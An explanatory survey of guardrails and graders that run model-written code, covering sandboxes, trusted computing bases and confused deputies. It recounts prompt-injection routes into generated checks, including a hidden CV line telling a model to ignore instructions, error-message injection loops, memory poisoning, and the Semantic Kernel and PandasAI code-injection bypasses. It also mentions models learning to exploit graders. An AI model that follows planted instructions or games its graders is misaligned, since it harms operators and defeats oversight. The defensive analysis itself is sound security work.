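# When a safety checker runs code written by a model: attack surface, failed sandboxes and isolation

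## What does it mean for a safety checker to run code a model wrote?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by querying a database, editing files or booking a flight. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so developers use other systems to monitor them. A checker is any system that decides whether an AI's action or output is acceptable, such as a grader, an evaluator or a code-review tool. A guardrail is a checker that runs alongside an agent, called the target agent, and can block its actions, but only those that pass through the guardrail. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and none of the eight set-ups it compares checks all of them.

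A safety checker returns a verdict, such as allow or deny. Many checkers ask a second language model to judge the material, but that costs money and the judgment can change from one run to the next. A second model is also unnecessary for many questions. Tobias (2026) points out in *Designing the runtime for Langfuse code evaluators* that a few lines of code can check whether an answer is valid JSON, a common data format, and will give the same result every time. (Langfuse is a platform that records and scores what AI applications do.) Some checkers therefore run programs. It then matters who wrote the program, and the author may well be a language model.

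### Three arrangements

A checker can write the program itself. The operator supplies a rule in ordinary language, a model turns the rule and the details of the case into a short program, called a generated check, and the checker runs it and takes the result as its verdict. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that works this way.

In test-based grading, the grader has to run code written by the model it is judging. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems, each with a handful of tests, and counted a model's program as correct if it passed them. They drew 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 for one full measurement, far more than anyone would read beforehand. People wrote the tests, so the risk came from the programs, which Chen and colleagues ran behind gVisor, a layer between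 a program and the machine's real operating system. *SandboxEval* (2025) notes that the literature on code generation had rarely discussed how researchers might test the security of their own set-ups.

Evaluator platforms store small scoring programs and run them on their customers' data. Phoenix, a tool from Arize, accepts a function in Python or TypeScript and records the label, score and explanation it returns. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a similar service, now being phased out, in which a customer's Python function returns a number. The function gets two minutes, two gigabytes of memory and no network access. Customers presumably used to write these programs themselves, but *Manage evaluators via MCP* (Wochinger, June 2026) announced that an agent connected to Langfuse can look through failed runs, write an evaluator that catches the failure, and run it on live data.

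The arrangements differ mainly in who wrote the code. In a generated check, the code comes from a model that is at least nominally meant to help the checker. In test-based grading, it comes from the model being tested. A platform may not know who or what wrote the code it runs.

### A hospital example

Xiang and colleagues give an example of how little a generated check may need. An administrator at a hospital asks an agent for a patient's lab results, but the hospital doesn't allow general administrative staff to read the lab database. Before the agent's query goes through, the guardrail's model writes a check and the guardrail runs it.

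In simplified form, the check compares two lists. The first, *N*, holds the databases that the request needs, say *patient* and *lab*. The second, *A*, holds the databases that the administrator's role may read, which include *patient* but not *lab*. The verdict is "allow" exactly when everything in *N* is also in *A* (*N* ⊆ *A*). Here *lab* is not in *A*, so the verdict is "deny". The published system also compares individual columns, and it reports any needed database or column that the role may not read.

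The check compares two short lists and returns one label. It needs no files, network connection or password. However, GuardAgent's default language is Python, which does not itself limit a program to comparing lists. An ordinary Python program can also open files, make network connections and start other programs.

### Where the check runs and what it can touch

The damage a bad check could do depends on where it runs. An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory and permissions, and one process ordinarily cannot read another's memory. But a Python program can also execute text as code inside its own process. If the guardrail runs a check this way, the check is not isolated from the guardrail and can do whatever the guardrail can.

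*Custom Code Evaluator*, a manual page for Agenta, another evaluation platform, says that self-hosted copies run evaluator code "with no sandbox in the services process" by default. Agenta considers this suitable for trusted use by a single group and advises operators of shared installations to choose a stronger setting.

A process's privileges are its rights to open files, contact other machines and start other programs. It may also hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove that it may use another service. The hospital's guardrail probably holds a key for the language model that writes its checks, and perhaps a password for the database where it logs its verdicts, but the check needs neither. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, lists the resources at stake as the file system,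 processes, the network and any credentials within reach.

The usual engineering safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. Tobias describes how Langfuse applies this rule to code from thousands of teams, which may run near other teams' data. The company gives an evaluator none of Langfuse's own credentials, blocks its access to internal and external networks, and stops it after two seconds.

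The host is everything outside the check, meaning the guardrail's own program and the machine it runs on. A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". Sandboxes that fit this definition vary widely in strength. An in-process sandbox relies on restrictions in the programming language and shares a process with the program it protects. Other sandboxes run the code in a separate process or in a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. A sandbox escape happens when code inside gains access to something on the host that the sandbox should have blocked.

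Disclosed flaws usually receive a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability, and a CVSS score that rates its severity from 0 to 10. The CVE can come long after the first report. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* gives the timeline for PandasAI, a library that turns plain-language questions about data into Python code and runs it. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and CVE-2024-12366 came out in February 2025. A tool with no CVE may be secure, but it's also possible that nobody has examined it or that a CVE is still pending.

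### Why a well-meant model still writes untrusted code

Untrusted code is code whose author, or whose author's inputs, may be hostile or mistaken. The code that a model writes for the hospital's checks can be untrusted even if the model has no bad aims, because the code depends on the prompt and other people supply much of the prompt. It includes the administrator's request and the target agent's log, which may quote a patient record or an email from outside.

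This matters because of prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Although the recruiter thinks of the CV as data, the model receives it and the recruiter's instructions as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the two. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix.

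The hidden line in the recruiter's case corrupts an opinion, but if the model's output is a program that a machine runs, the same trick may corrupt what the machine does. NVIDIA concludes that when a model follows untrusted input, the code it produces is also untrusted. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Under that rule, if the hospital's model writes a check after reading an outsider's email, the check should run with only the rights the hospital would give a program sent in by that outsider.

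Model-written code can do harm even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that generated programs are often wrong, and a wrong program can delete a file just as a hostile one can. In test-based grading, training may add to the risk, because models sometimes learn during training to exploit weaknesses in the model that grades them, as OpenAI warns. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, neither assumes nor rules out that a model has bad aims, and calls for protections that hold in both cases.

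### The parts that have to work

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of parts that must work for a security claim to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and software, that enforce a security policy. A part is "trusted" if the claim depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. The claim still holds if a component outside the TCB fails or becomes malicious. Designers try to keep the TCB small so that there is less to get right and less to attack.

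Suppose a programmer wrote the code that compares the two lists. The claim that no administrator obtains lab data through the hospital's agent then depends on that code, the table of roles, whatever works out which databases a query needs, and the Python interpreter and operating system underneath. Someone can read and test the comparison code, and it won't change afterwards.

When a model generates the check, the comparison is new each time, so the claim also depends on that model and everything in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action according to the policy, at the centre of the trusted computing base (TCB). A generated check does part of the monitor's job, but a model writes it, and the paper recommends keeping models outside the TCB. The paper lists validating model-generated checks as an open problem.

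A separate claim is that the host stays safe whatever the check does. This is hardly an issue when a programmer writes the check, because the guardrail only runs code that its owners chose. When a model generates the check, the interpreter and the sandbox have to withstand programs that nobody has seen before, some of which may be hostile. If the sandbox holds, the check is no longer part of the TCB for the host's safety. It is still part of the TCB for the verdict, because a wrong check gives a wrong verdict even in a perfect sandbox.

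Running generated code therefore clearly enlarges the TCB compared with applying a fixed rule. The case is less clear when the alternative is a checker that just asks a model for its opinion, because that checker's verdict already depends on a model. Running code adds the machinery needed to execute it, but also gives the operator a program that people can read, keep and run again.

Published definitions differ on this point. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" but counts its weights and system prompt as part of the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the sandboxes that run its code. Both descriptions fit the hospital's guardrail fairly well, because its verdict depends on a component that nobody has good grounds to rely on.

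### The question

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data or code into a system. Every checker has one, since every checker reads material that others wrote. Running model-written code may create a new one, with entry points that a checker without code execution lacks. If it does, whether an operator should use such a checker depends on how well the available sandboxes can contain a program as small as the hospital's, and on whether generated checks are accurate enough to justify the added risk.

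## How do guardrails that write their own checks work, and how sound are the checks?

GuardAgent, the 2024 system behind the hospital example, introduced the idea of a guardrail that writes a new program for each case. Later systems write the check before the target agent starts work, or store old checks and reuse them. In published tests, checks written as code have mostly outperformed a model's judgment without code, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the kind of rule and on which model is judging.

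### From a written rule to a verdict

GuardAgent's operator supplies in advance the safety requests, which are the rules in ordinary language, and a specification of what the target agent does and how its inputs and logs are laid out. For each case, the guardrail also receives the user's request to the target agent and the agent's log, which includes its reasoning and proposed action. In the hospital, the safety requests list the databases and columns open to each role, and the log contains the code the agent would run to query them.

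GuardAgent first retrieves the few most similar cases from its memory. Each case holds an earlier input and log, along with the plan and the check that the model wrote for them. GuardAgent measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Xiang and colleagues used one example for hospital questions and three for web tasks, and wrote those examples by hand.

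The model then writes a plan with four steps. It identifies the kind of rule, picks out the part that concerns this user, lists what the target agent's action would touch, and ends with an instruction to compare the two. A second call to the model turns the plan into code. In lightly simplified notation:

*C* = LLM(*I*(*F*), *D*₁, …, *D*ₖ, *x*, *y*, *P*)

*C* is the finished check. *F* is a toolbox of functions that people wrote in advance, and *I*(*F*) is the instruction to write code using those functions. *D*₁ to *D*ₖ are the *k* retrieved examples, *x* is the user's request to the target agent, *y* is the agent's log, and *P* is the plan. GuardAgent then runs the check:

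(label, reasons) = *E*(*C*, *F*)

*E* is the engine that executes the code, by default Python. A label of 0 lets the action through and a label of 1 blocks it. The reasons list the forbidden databases or the violated rules.

In the experiments, the toolbox held two functions, one for comparing lists of databases and one for comparing a user's details with a rule. A generated check was therefore mostly data, because the model only wrote two lists into a short program and called a function on them. The published rule-comparing function uses Python's "eval", which runs text as code, although a fixed table of comparisons would do the same job. An operator who limited checks to the two approved functions would still need to fix the rule-comparing one.

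If a check crashes, the model reads the error message and rewrites the code, up to three times. Xiang and colleagues rarely needed this step. When they removed the toolbox and the examples, 29 of 316 checks failed to run, and debugging fixed nine. Debugging doesn't help when a check runs but compares the wrong lists, because Python reports no error.

### What code adds to a model's opinion

Xiang and colleagues built two benchmarks. EICU-AC has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, each asked by a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and the guardrail should refuse 162 of them. ChatGPT suggested which of ten databases each role may read, and clinicians reviewed the suggestions. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. Half the tasks break a rule. For comparison, the same models judged the same cases in prose instead of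 code, with the same number of examples. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Hospital, prose | Hospital, code | Web, prose | Web, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.1 | 98.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 98.4 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 93.0 |

Code won in all eight comparisons, but with GPT-4 its lead on the hospital questions was only four cases out of 316. The published precision and recall imply that the prose judge refused eight permitted requests there and let no forbidden ones through, while the code refused no permitted requests and let four forbidden ones through. A hospital might well prefer the prose judge's mistakes. GPT-4's code was clearly better on the web tasks, but it still missed 20 of the 100 violations, compared with 35 for the prose judge.

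The generated checks had a larger advantage in explaining refusals. With GPT-4, they correctly named everything off limits in 97.5% of the hospital cases that called for a refusal, compared with 67.9% for the prose judge. That difference would probably matter to an administrator who has to investigate a refusal.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the gains to avoiding two kinds of error that the prose judge made. In one case, a nurse's question needed the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not read the diagnosis database. The prose judge added it to the nurse's list of permitted databases and approved the request. In another, two databases had a column with the same name, but administrators could read only one of them, and the prose judge confused the two. The generated check stored each column under its own database, so the names couldn't clash.

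Python compares two lists exactly, however long they are, but the model still has to write the lists. If it had put diagnosis in the nurse's list, the comparison would have given the wrong result. The model also has to identify which rule applies. On the web tasks, GPT-4 had the most trouble with the rule that restricts searches for films, music and videos to certain countries, and in every failure it failed to link the user's query to the rule.

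The advantage may also shrink as models improve. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares a guardrail that keeps its checks as text with several others on the same two benchmarks. GPT-4o, judging in prose with one example, got 99.0% of the web tasks right, compared with 90.0% for GuardAgent. On the hospital questions GPT-4o scored 92.1% with an example and 97.2% without one, so GuardAgent kept a small lead. The comparison is uneven because GuardAgent ran on the older GPT-4, but it suggests that part of the gain in 2024 came from weaknesses in the prose judges of the time.

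### Writing the check in advance

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison with 2025 models. Its system writes a check once, from the operator's rule and a description of the target agent, and then applies it to every action. Before the system uses the check, a model looks for ambiguities in the rule and writes tests for the code, and a program verifier tries to prove the code correct. The proof has the form {*A*} *p* {*B*}, meaning that if condition *A* holds when program *p* starts, then *p* finishes and condition *B* holds afterwards.

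In tests on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, both VeriGuard and a prose judge with the same information stopped every attack. Agents finished more of their legitimate work under VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the prose judge, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro they completed 67.3% and 51.5%. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models already detect violations well, and that blocking only the harmful part of what an agent does is harder.

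Some of that difference may come from how the guardrail responds after it denies an action. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same checks, agents completed 38.1% of their tasks when VeriGuard blocked the offending action, and 63.3% when it stopped only the suspicious tool call, reported which rule the agent had broken, and prompted the agent for a new plan.

VeriGuard also got every hospital question right with each of three models, and between 95.1% and 97.2% of the web tasks. A model writes conditions *A* and *B* as well as the program, so the proof behind these checks shows only that the code matches the model's reading of the rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that reading. At run time another model extracts the facts that the check needs from the agent's data, and nothing proves that it extracts them correctly.

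Writing the check in advance also lets the operator read it before it runs, as they would a programmer's code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes GuardAgent with guardrails that make violations less likely but can't rule them out. It instead favors symbolic guardrails, which enforce fixed rules without calling a model.

### Judges that run code

Models that grade answers show a similar split between exact questions and broad ones. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write and run Python while it compares answers. One test asked for a letter, written in capitals, that uses the character O at least 40 times. The trained judge ran code and counted 58 and 60 in the two candidate answers. An untrained model of the same size counted in prose, got 23 and 20, and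 chose the wrong answer.

When Xu and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3 models access to Python, average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point or fell. After training, the judge that could run code beat a text-only judge trained on the same data at reasoning and at checking whether answers followed instructions, but it did slightly worse on chat and safety. Training had discouraged the use of code on safety questions by giving the judge full reward only if it answered without running any.

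The gains can be larger for judging software. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review, cites a system in which the ability to run code raised a judge's agreement with the correct answers from below 42% to about 72%. Some designers still avoid running code. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests judges that only read code, because running many programs takes computing power and requires managing their environments. The judge in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) checks technical claims with a search tool instead.

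### A library of checks that grows

GuardAgent's rules were explicit, and the operator wrote them down. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, aim at risks that nobody has listed beforehand. Their system, EVOLVE, works in four stages:

- Generation: a model examines the user's request and the agent's planned actions, names the risk, and decides whether it needs a check. If so, it writes a Python function that takes the request and the action as text and returns "true" when it finds a risk.
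- Reuse: a model searches the library for an older check aimed at the same risk. If it finds a close match, it merges the two.
- Audit: the system runs the check in a sandbox, and a model reviews the code for security weaknesses.
- Repair: the model rewrites a check that fails the audit, up to three times. Checks that pass join the library, and EVOLVE discards the rest.

GuardAgent uses the program's output as the verdict, while in EVOLVE a model gives the final verdict and treats the program's output as evidence. Because that model is prompted to be cautious about rejecting requests, it can allow a request even when a check has found a risk.

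The library grew from 21 checks after the first batch to 84 by the end in a test on 252 records of agents using everyday applications, with GPT-4o as the model. The rate at which EVOLVE reused existing checks rose from 55.8% to 81.9%.

Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with 1,740 records in total, about half of them safe. They ran four models and scored each guardrail by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. EVOLVE scored between 0.87 and 0.92, while GuardAgent scored between 0.34 and 0.77 on the same records and models. GuardAgent had scored much higher on its own benchmarks, but it was built to apply an operator's rules, and these cases are mostly about recognising danger.

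Unlike a fixed guardrail, EVOLVE added checks as it moved through each benchmark, so later cases could benefit from checks written for earlier ones. To measure the library's own contribution, Yang and colleagues froze it and ran GPT-4o with and without it on the 252 application records. Accuracy was 78.2% with the library and 62.7% without.

Counts reconstructed from the published rates make this result look less impressive. Of the 252 records, 155 were risky and 97 were safe. Without the library, GPT-4o flagged 152 of the risky records but also 91 of the safe ones. This was barely better than flagging every record, which would have scored 61.5%. With the library, it flagged 153 risky records and 53 safe ones. The checks therefore helped almost entirely by preventing false alarms, and GPT-4o still flagged more than half of the safe records.

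The library appears to have come from the same 252 records, so the test doesn't show how well the checks would work on new cases. The version with the library also averaged 3.24 model calls per case, compared with one call without it, and included a separate risk analysis. Some of the improvement could come from the additional calls and analysis. In another experiment, with DeepSeek, removing the reuse stage lowered EVOLVE's F1 only from 0.91 to 0.89, so storing checks seems to add little accuracy, though it may save work.

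### Reworded requests

Yang and colleagues also took 50 risky cases and disguised the requests in four ways, including translation and jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training). EVOLVE caught all 50 of the jailbreak requests, 94% of those nested inside other text, and 92% of those translated. CoTSafe, a guardrail that relies on prompts alone, fell from 88% to 64% on the nested requests.

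Every case in this test was risky, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether EVOLVE held up because it interpreted the disguised requests correctly or because it flags requests readily. It also doesn't show what happens when an attacker aims hostile text at the model that writes the check.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the code, which they say inspects the agent's actions rather than the wording of the request. Their printed examples only partly support that. One privacy check searches the action's text for phrases such as "bypass security" or "remove audit trail", which an agent leaking data would have little reason to write. An early email check raises an alarm when a request mentions health or other private data and the action lacks a word such as "encrypt", but it doesn't check whether the email is encrypted. A third example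 is more substantial, since for some actions it parses the agent's Python code and looks for risky modules.

Checks like the first two are reliable only in the limited sense that they give the same answer to the same text every time. That answer may have little to do with the risk. The hospital comparison works much better because the rule itself is about lists.

### Flaws in the checks themselves

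In the EVOLVE study, Yang and colleagues told the model to avoid ten kinds of security weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The ten include building operating-system commands or database queries out of untrusted text, writing sensitive data to logs, and leaving out authentication. A language model then judged whether each check had any of these weaknesses. Yang and colleagues call the checks that did "vulnerable guardrail tools". On average, these tools made up over 20% of newly written checks with both DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o on smart-device tasks.

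Auditing and repair cut the flagged share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek on programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o on finance tasks.

A model's judgment is weak evidence on its own, particularly when models also wrote and repaired the code. Yang and colleagues therefore asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing the model's answers. Across the three benchmarks, the researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 checks before the audit and 26 of 360 after repair, while the model had flagged 89 and 25. The model's answers matched the researchers' on more than 90% of checks in every sample, so the weaknesses are probably real and the repairs probably work.

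These figures come from reviewers who read the code for ten types of weakness. The study does not report that anyone attacked the checks, so the figures don't show how many of the flaws are exploitable. For example, a check that mishandles an operating-system command is dangerous only if it is allowed to run commands. The ten types also come from general software. Out-of-bounds writes, for instance, are common in languages such as C but hard to produce in ordinary Python.

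If 8.2% of checks still had a flagged weakness, an operator's library of 84 would contain about seven such checks. This is only a rough illustration, because the 8.2% comes from DeepSeek on programming tasks and the 84 checks come from GPT-4o on everyday applications. The estimate may also be too high, because EVOLVE discards checks that fail three repairs. Human review found only six repaired checks with a weakness that the model had missed. If EVOLVE had discarded every check that the model still flagged, six flawed checks would have remained among 335, and at that rate a library of 84 would contain one or two.

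Even one or two flawed checks are a concern if they are reused. A flaw in a GuardAgent check normally affects only one case, unless GuardAgent saves the check to memory as an example for later cases. A flawed check in EVOLVE's library can run again whenever a similar request arrives, and the merging stage can copy the flaw into new checks.

### Where the checks run

Xiang and colleagues don't mention any isolation for GuardAgent's checks, such as a separate process, a container, or limits on file and network access. That is understandable in a study of accuracy on prepared data, but an operator who copied the design would have to add the isolation.

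Yang and colleagues write that, by default, EVOLVE runs each check in a Docker container, which separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine but shares the core of its operating system. They call this environment strictly isolated but don't give the container's permissions or network settings. They also offer a second mode, in which a language model predicts the result of the check instead of running it.

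The prompts printed in the study use the second mode, in which the model only needs "to simulate execution and return the result". It is therefore unclear how many of EVOLVE's published results came from code that actually ran. Simulation protects the host completely from the check, since no generated code runs. But it also gives up the main reason for writing code, because the output is again a model's prediction of what the code would return.

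## What can an attacker reach through a generated check, and how does hostile text get into one?

A checker that only reads can return a wrong verdict, but it can't do much other damage. Suppose the hospital's guardrail only asked a model for its opinion of each query, and the administrator added a sentence to a query that misled the model. The guardrail would wrongly approve the query, and the administrator would see a patient's lab results. The model could not open a file or contact another machine, because it only returns an opinion.

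If the guardrail writes and runs a program instead, the same sentence may change what the program does. Without isolation, the program runs with the guardrail's privileges. The attacker may then get a wrong verdict and also gain access to anything the guardrail can reach.

### What is at stake

| Asset | Checker that only reads | Checker that also runs code |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Hostile text can mislead the model in the case at hand | Code can also interfere with the guardrail itself and so with later verdicts |
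| Credentials | Out of reach unless they appear in the prompt | Within reach if the check shares the guardrail's process or files |
| Logs | May record a misleading explanation | Code may change or delete entries |
| Availability | Long inputs cost time and money | A check can also crash, hang or use up the machine's memory |
| Stored checks | None | A bad check can stay in the library and run again |

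The entries in the right-hand column apply when nothing isolates the check. A good sandbox removes most of them, but a sandboxed check can still return the wrong verdict or be added to the library.

Availability matters because the operator has to decide what happens when a check returns no verdict. An attacker who can crash the check can get an action through if the default is to allow it, or halt the agent if the default is to block it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes ScopeGate, a program that compares an agent's tool calls with fixed rules and denies the call on any error. Xiang and colleagues counted a refusal only when GuardAgent printed a denial message, so a check that crashed would presumably have counted as an approval. That would be a bad default for a real hospital, though it hardly affected their results, since every hospital check that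 GPT-4 wrote with the full toolbox ran the first time.

Repeated failures also take time. One round of debugging took GuardAgent about 15 seconds on the hospital questions and 18 on the web tasks. Without a limit on rounds, debugging can go on for much longer. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the error messages that coding agents received. One attack kept agents in a loop of debugging and testing, which made them process more than 2,000 times as much text as the task normally required.

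### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its home directory to record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing file in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

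Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when the compiler was given permission to write in its home directory. The compiler then ran with two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and nothing in the system tied each file to the correct set. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

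*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a version of the definition for AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent accesses a resource for a user even though

(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

Its example is an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The hospital administrator's request for lab results is the same kind of case, and the hospital has a guardrail to catch it.

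However, the guardrail can also be a confused deputy. Someone whose email ends up in the target agent's log has no right to the guardrail's model key or its record of verdicts, but the guardrail has access to both. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same relation between agents, where a compromised agent with few privileges sends a forged message and an agent with more privileges acts on it. The target agent's log plays the role of that message for the guardrail.

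David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the damage it can do. Designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For a guardrail that writes its own checks, the main tool is a Python interpreter.

Mellafe Zuvic adds that letting a model set the limits on its own actions is circular, because one injection can corrupt both the action and the limits. The hospital's check is partly circular. It compares the databases a query needs with the databases the administrator's role may read, and GuardAgent's model writes both lists, so hostile text could corrupt either one. If ordinary code copied the second list from the operator's table, only the first would depend on the model.

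Mellafe Zuvic would go further and bar model output from every part of the policy, including rules written in advance. This would rule out generated checks altogether. ScopeGate, which follows this rule, blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why earlier calls had failed. These were small tests of the designer's own system. They also uncovered a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number. Handwritten checks have bugs too, but a programmer can fix such a bug once, while a model that writes a new check for each case may repeat it.

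### Where outside text enters

GuardAgent puts the hospital administrator's request into the prompts for the plan and the code, so the administrator writes part of the prompt for a check on their own access.

The target agent's log includes text from people further removed from the operator, such as whoever typed an entry into a patient's record. In the web experiments, the log quoted buttons and input fields from the page the agent was visiting. A website's owner, who may have no connection with the operator, can therefore write text that the model reads when it generates the check.

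If an operator lets GuardAgent's memory fill up with real cases, the examples it retrieves can carry text from one case into another. Handwritten examples, like those in the experiments, don't carry this risk. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) studies attackers who corrupt an agent's memory just by sending it queries. It covers EHRAgent, among other agents, which is the hospital agent that GuardAgent protects in the experiments. Like GuardAgent, EHRAgent retrieves past cases and writes code from them, and GuardAgent took its debugging step from EHRAgent.

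Hostile text can also enter through debugging, because the error messages that GuardAgent sends back to its model often quote the data that caused the error. Fu and colleagues tested how much the position of hostile text matters by giving coding agents the same text in a static file, in a log, or as an error message that followed from the agent's own action. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attacker's instruction in 8.9% of trials with the file, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

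Those results probably overstate the danger for a guardrail. The attacker in Fu and colleagues' work controlled the program that produced the error and could write the whole message. In GuardAgent, the Python interpreter generates the message, and an outsider could influence only part of it. The gap between the file and the log is more directly relevant, because every GuardAgent check depends on a log.

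EVOLVE, the system that keeps a library of checks, has more places where text can enter. The user's request appears in the prompts Yang and colleagues print for analysing the risk, writing the check, auditing it, repairing it and reaching the final verdict. This makes the audit less independent, because the model that reviews a check reads the same text that may have misled the model that wrote it. EVOLVE also runs each new check before the audit, so only the sandbox protects the host during the first run. The prompt for merging checks includes older ones, so a corrupted check can influence new ones.

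### Two flaws that followed the same route

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to direct hostile text at the model that writes a guardrail's code. Xiang and colleagues used ordinary requests, and Yang and colleagues disguised harmful requests without attacking the code-writing step. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a related test of a defence against jailbreaks. Its developers added standard injection phrases to harmful prompts to push the screening agent into an uncertain answer, and none worked reliably. That is mildly reassuring, but the test measured the agent's decisions and used known phrases, which a determined attacker would adapt.

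The best evidence about code comes from two flaws in systems that aren't checkers. One was in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft says its researchers found the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, and demonstrated it on an agent that searches for hotels. When a user asked for hotels in a city, the model passed the city's name to a search function, which inserted the name into a line of Python and ran the line with "eval". This is code injection, in which a program treats data as part of its own instructions.

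Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger, so the framework accepted only a single short function, rejected code that used any name on a denylist (a list of forbidden names, with all others allowed), and removed Python's built-in functions before running the code. The researchers still got past these safeguards because the list was incomplete and Python offers many ways to perform the same operation. With one prompt, they started a program of their choice on the machine that hosted the agent. The attack would work only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the framework's in-memory search store with default settings.

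Version 1.39.4 fixed the flaw with four layers of protection. One allowlist limits the code to basic operations such as comparisons and arithmetic, and another limits which functions it may call. A third layer lets the code refer only to the record it is filtering, and a denylist blocks dangerous attributes. Microsoft also tells operators to look for signs of an intrusion before the upgrade and, if they find any, to replace the credentials that the agent could reach.

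In this case, the model supplied only the name of a city, and the framework turned that name into code. Having the model fill in values instead of writing a program is therefore not enough to make a generated check safe if a later step runs those values as code. GuardAgent's rule-comparing function carries the same risk.

NVIDIA describes a case closer to a generated check, because the model wrote the whole program. The company's red team, which attacks its systems before outsiders do, examined an internal data-analysis tool that used the PandasAI library. A question first had to pass a prompt that restricted the topics, and another step then extracted the details about data and charts. The team wrote requests that got through both steps and led the model to produce hostile code. This result suggests that intermediate steps, such as GuardAgent's plan, offer little protection by themselves.

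PandasAI filtered the model's code before running it, but the filter missed functions that trusted libraries had imported from other libraries. The flaw was again code injection, this time through a model, and it let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting the application. In July 2024 the maintainers released a first fix, which stopped the attack NVIDIA had shown them. In November NVIDIA sent them a variant of the attack that still worked.

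The maintainers also added a model-based review of the code and an extension that lets developers run the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways around the review and recommends relying on the isolation. EVOLVE's audit and Docker container are similar measures.

Researchers found both flaws, and neither account reports an attack by criminals. The cases show that hostile text can pass through a model and become running code on the host, but not how often this would work against a guardrail.

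### When the agent already runs code

Some target agents run code even without a guardrail. EHRAgent answers each question by writing a Python program, so someone who can plant text in its prompt may already be able to run code at the hospital. A guardrail that runs code might therefore seem to give that attacker nothing new.

This is wrong for many agents. SeeAct, the web agent in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, works by clicking and typing on web pages. An operator who uses GuardAgent to check it adds a Python interpreter to a system that didn't need one.

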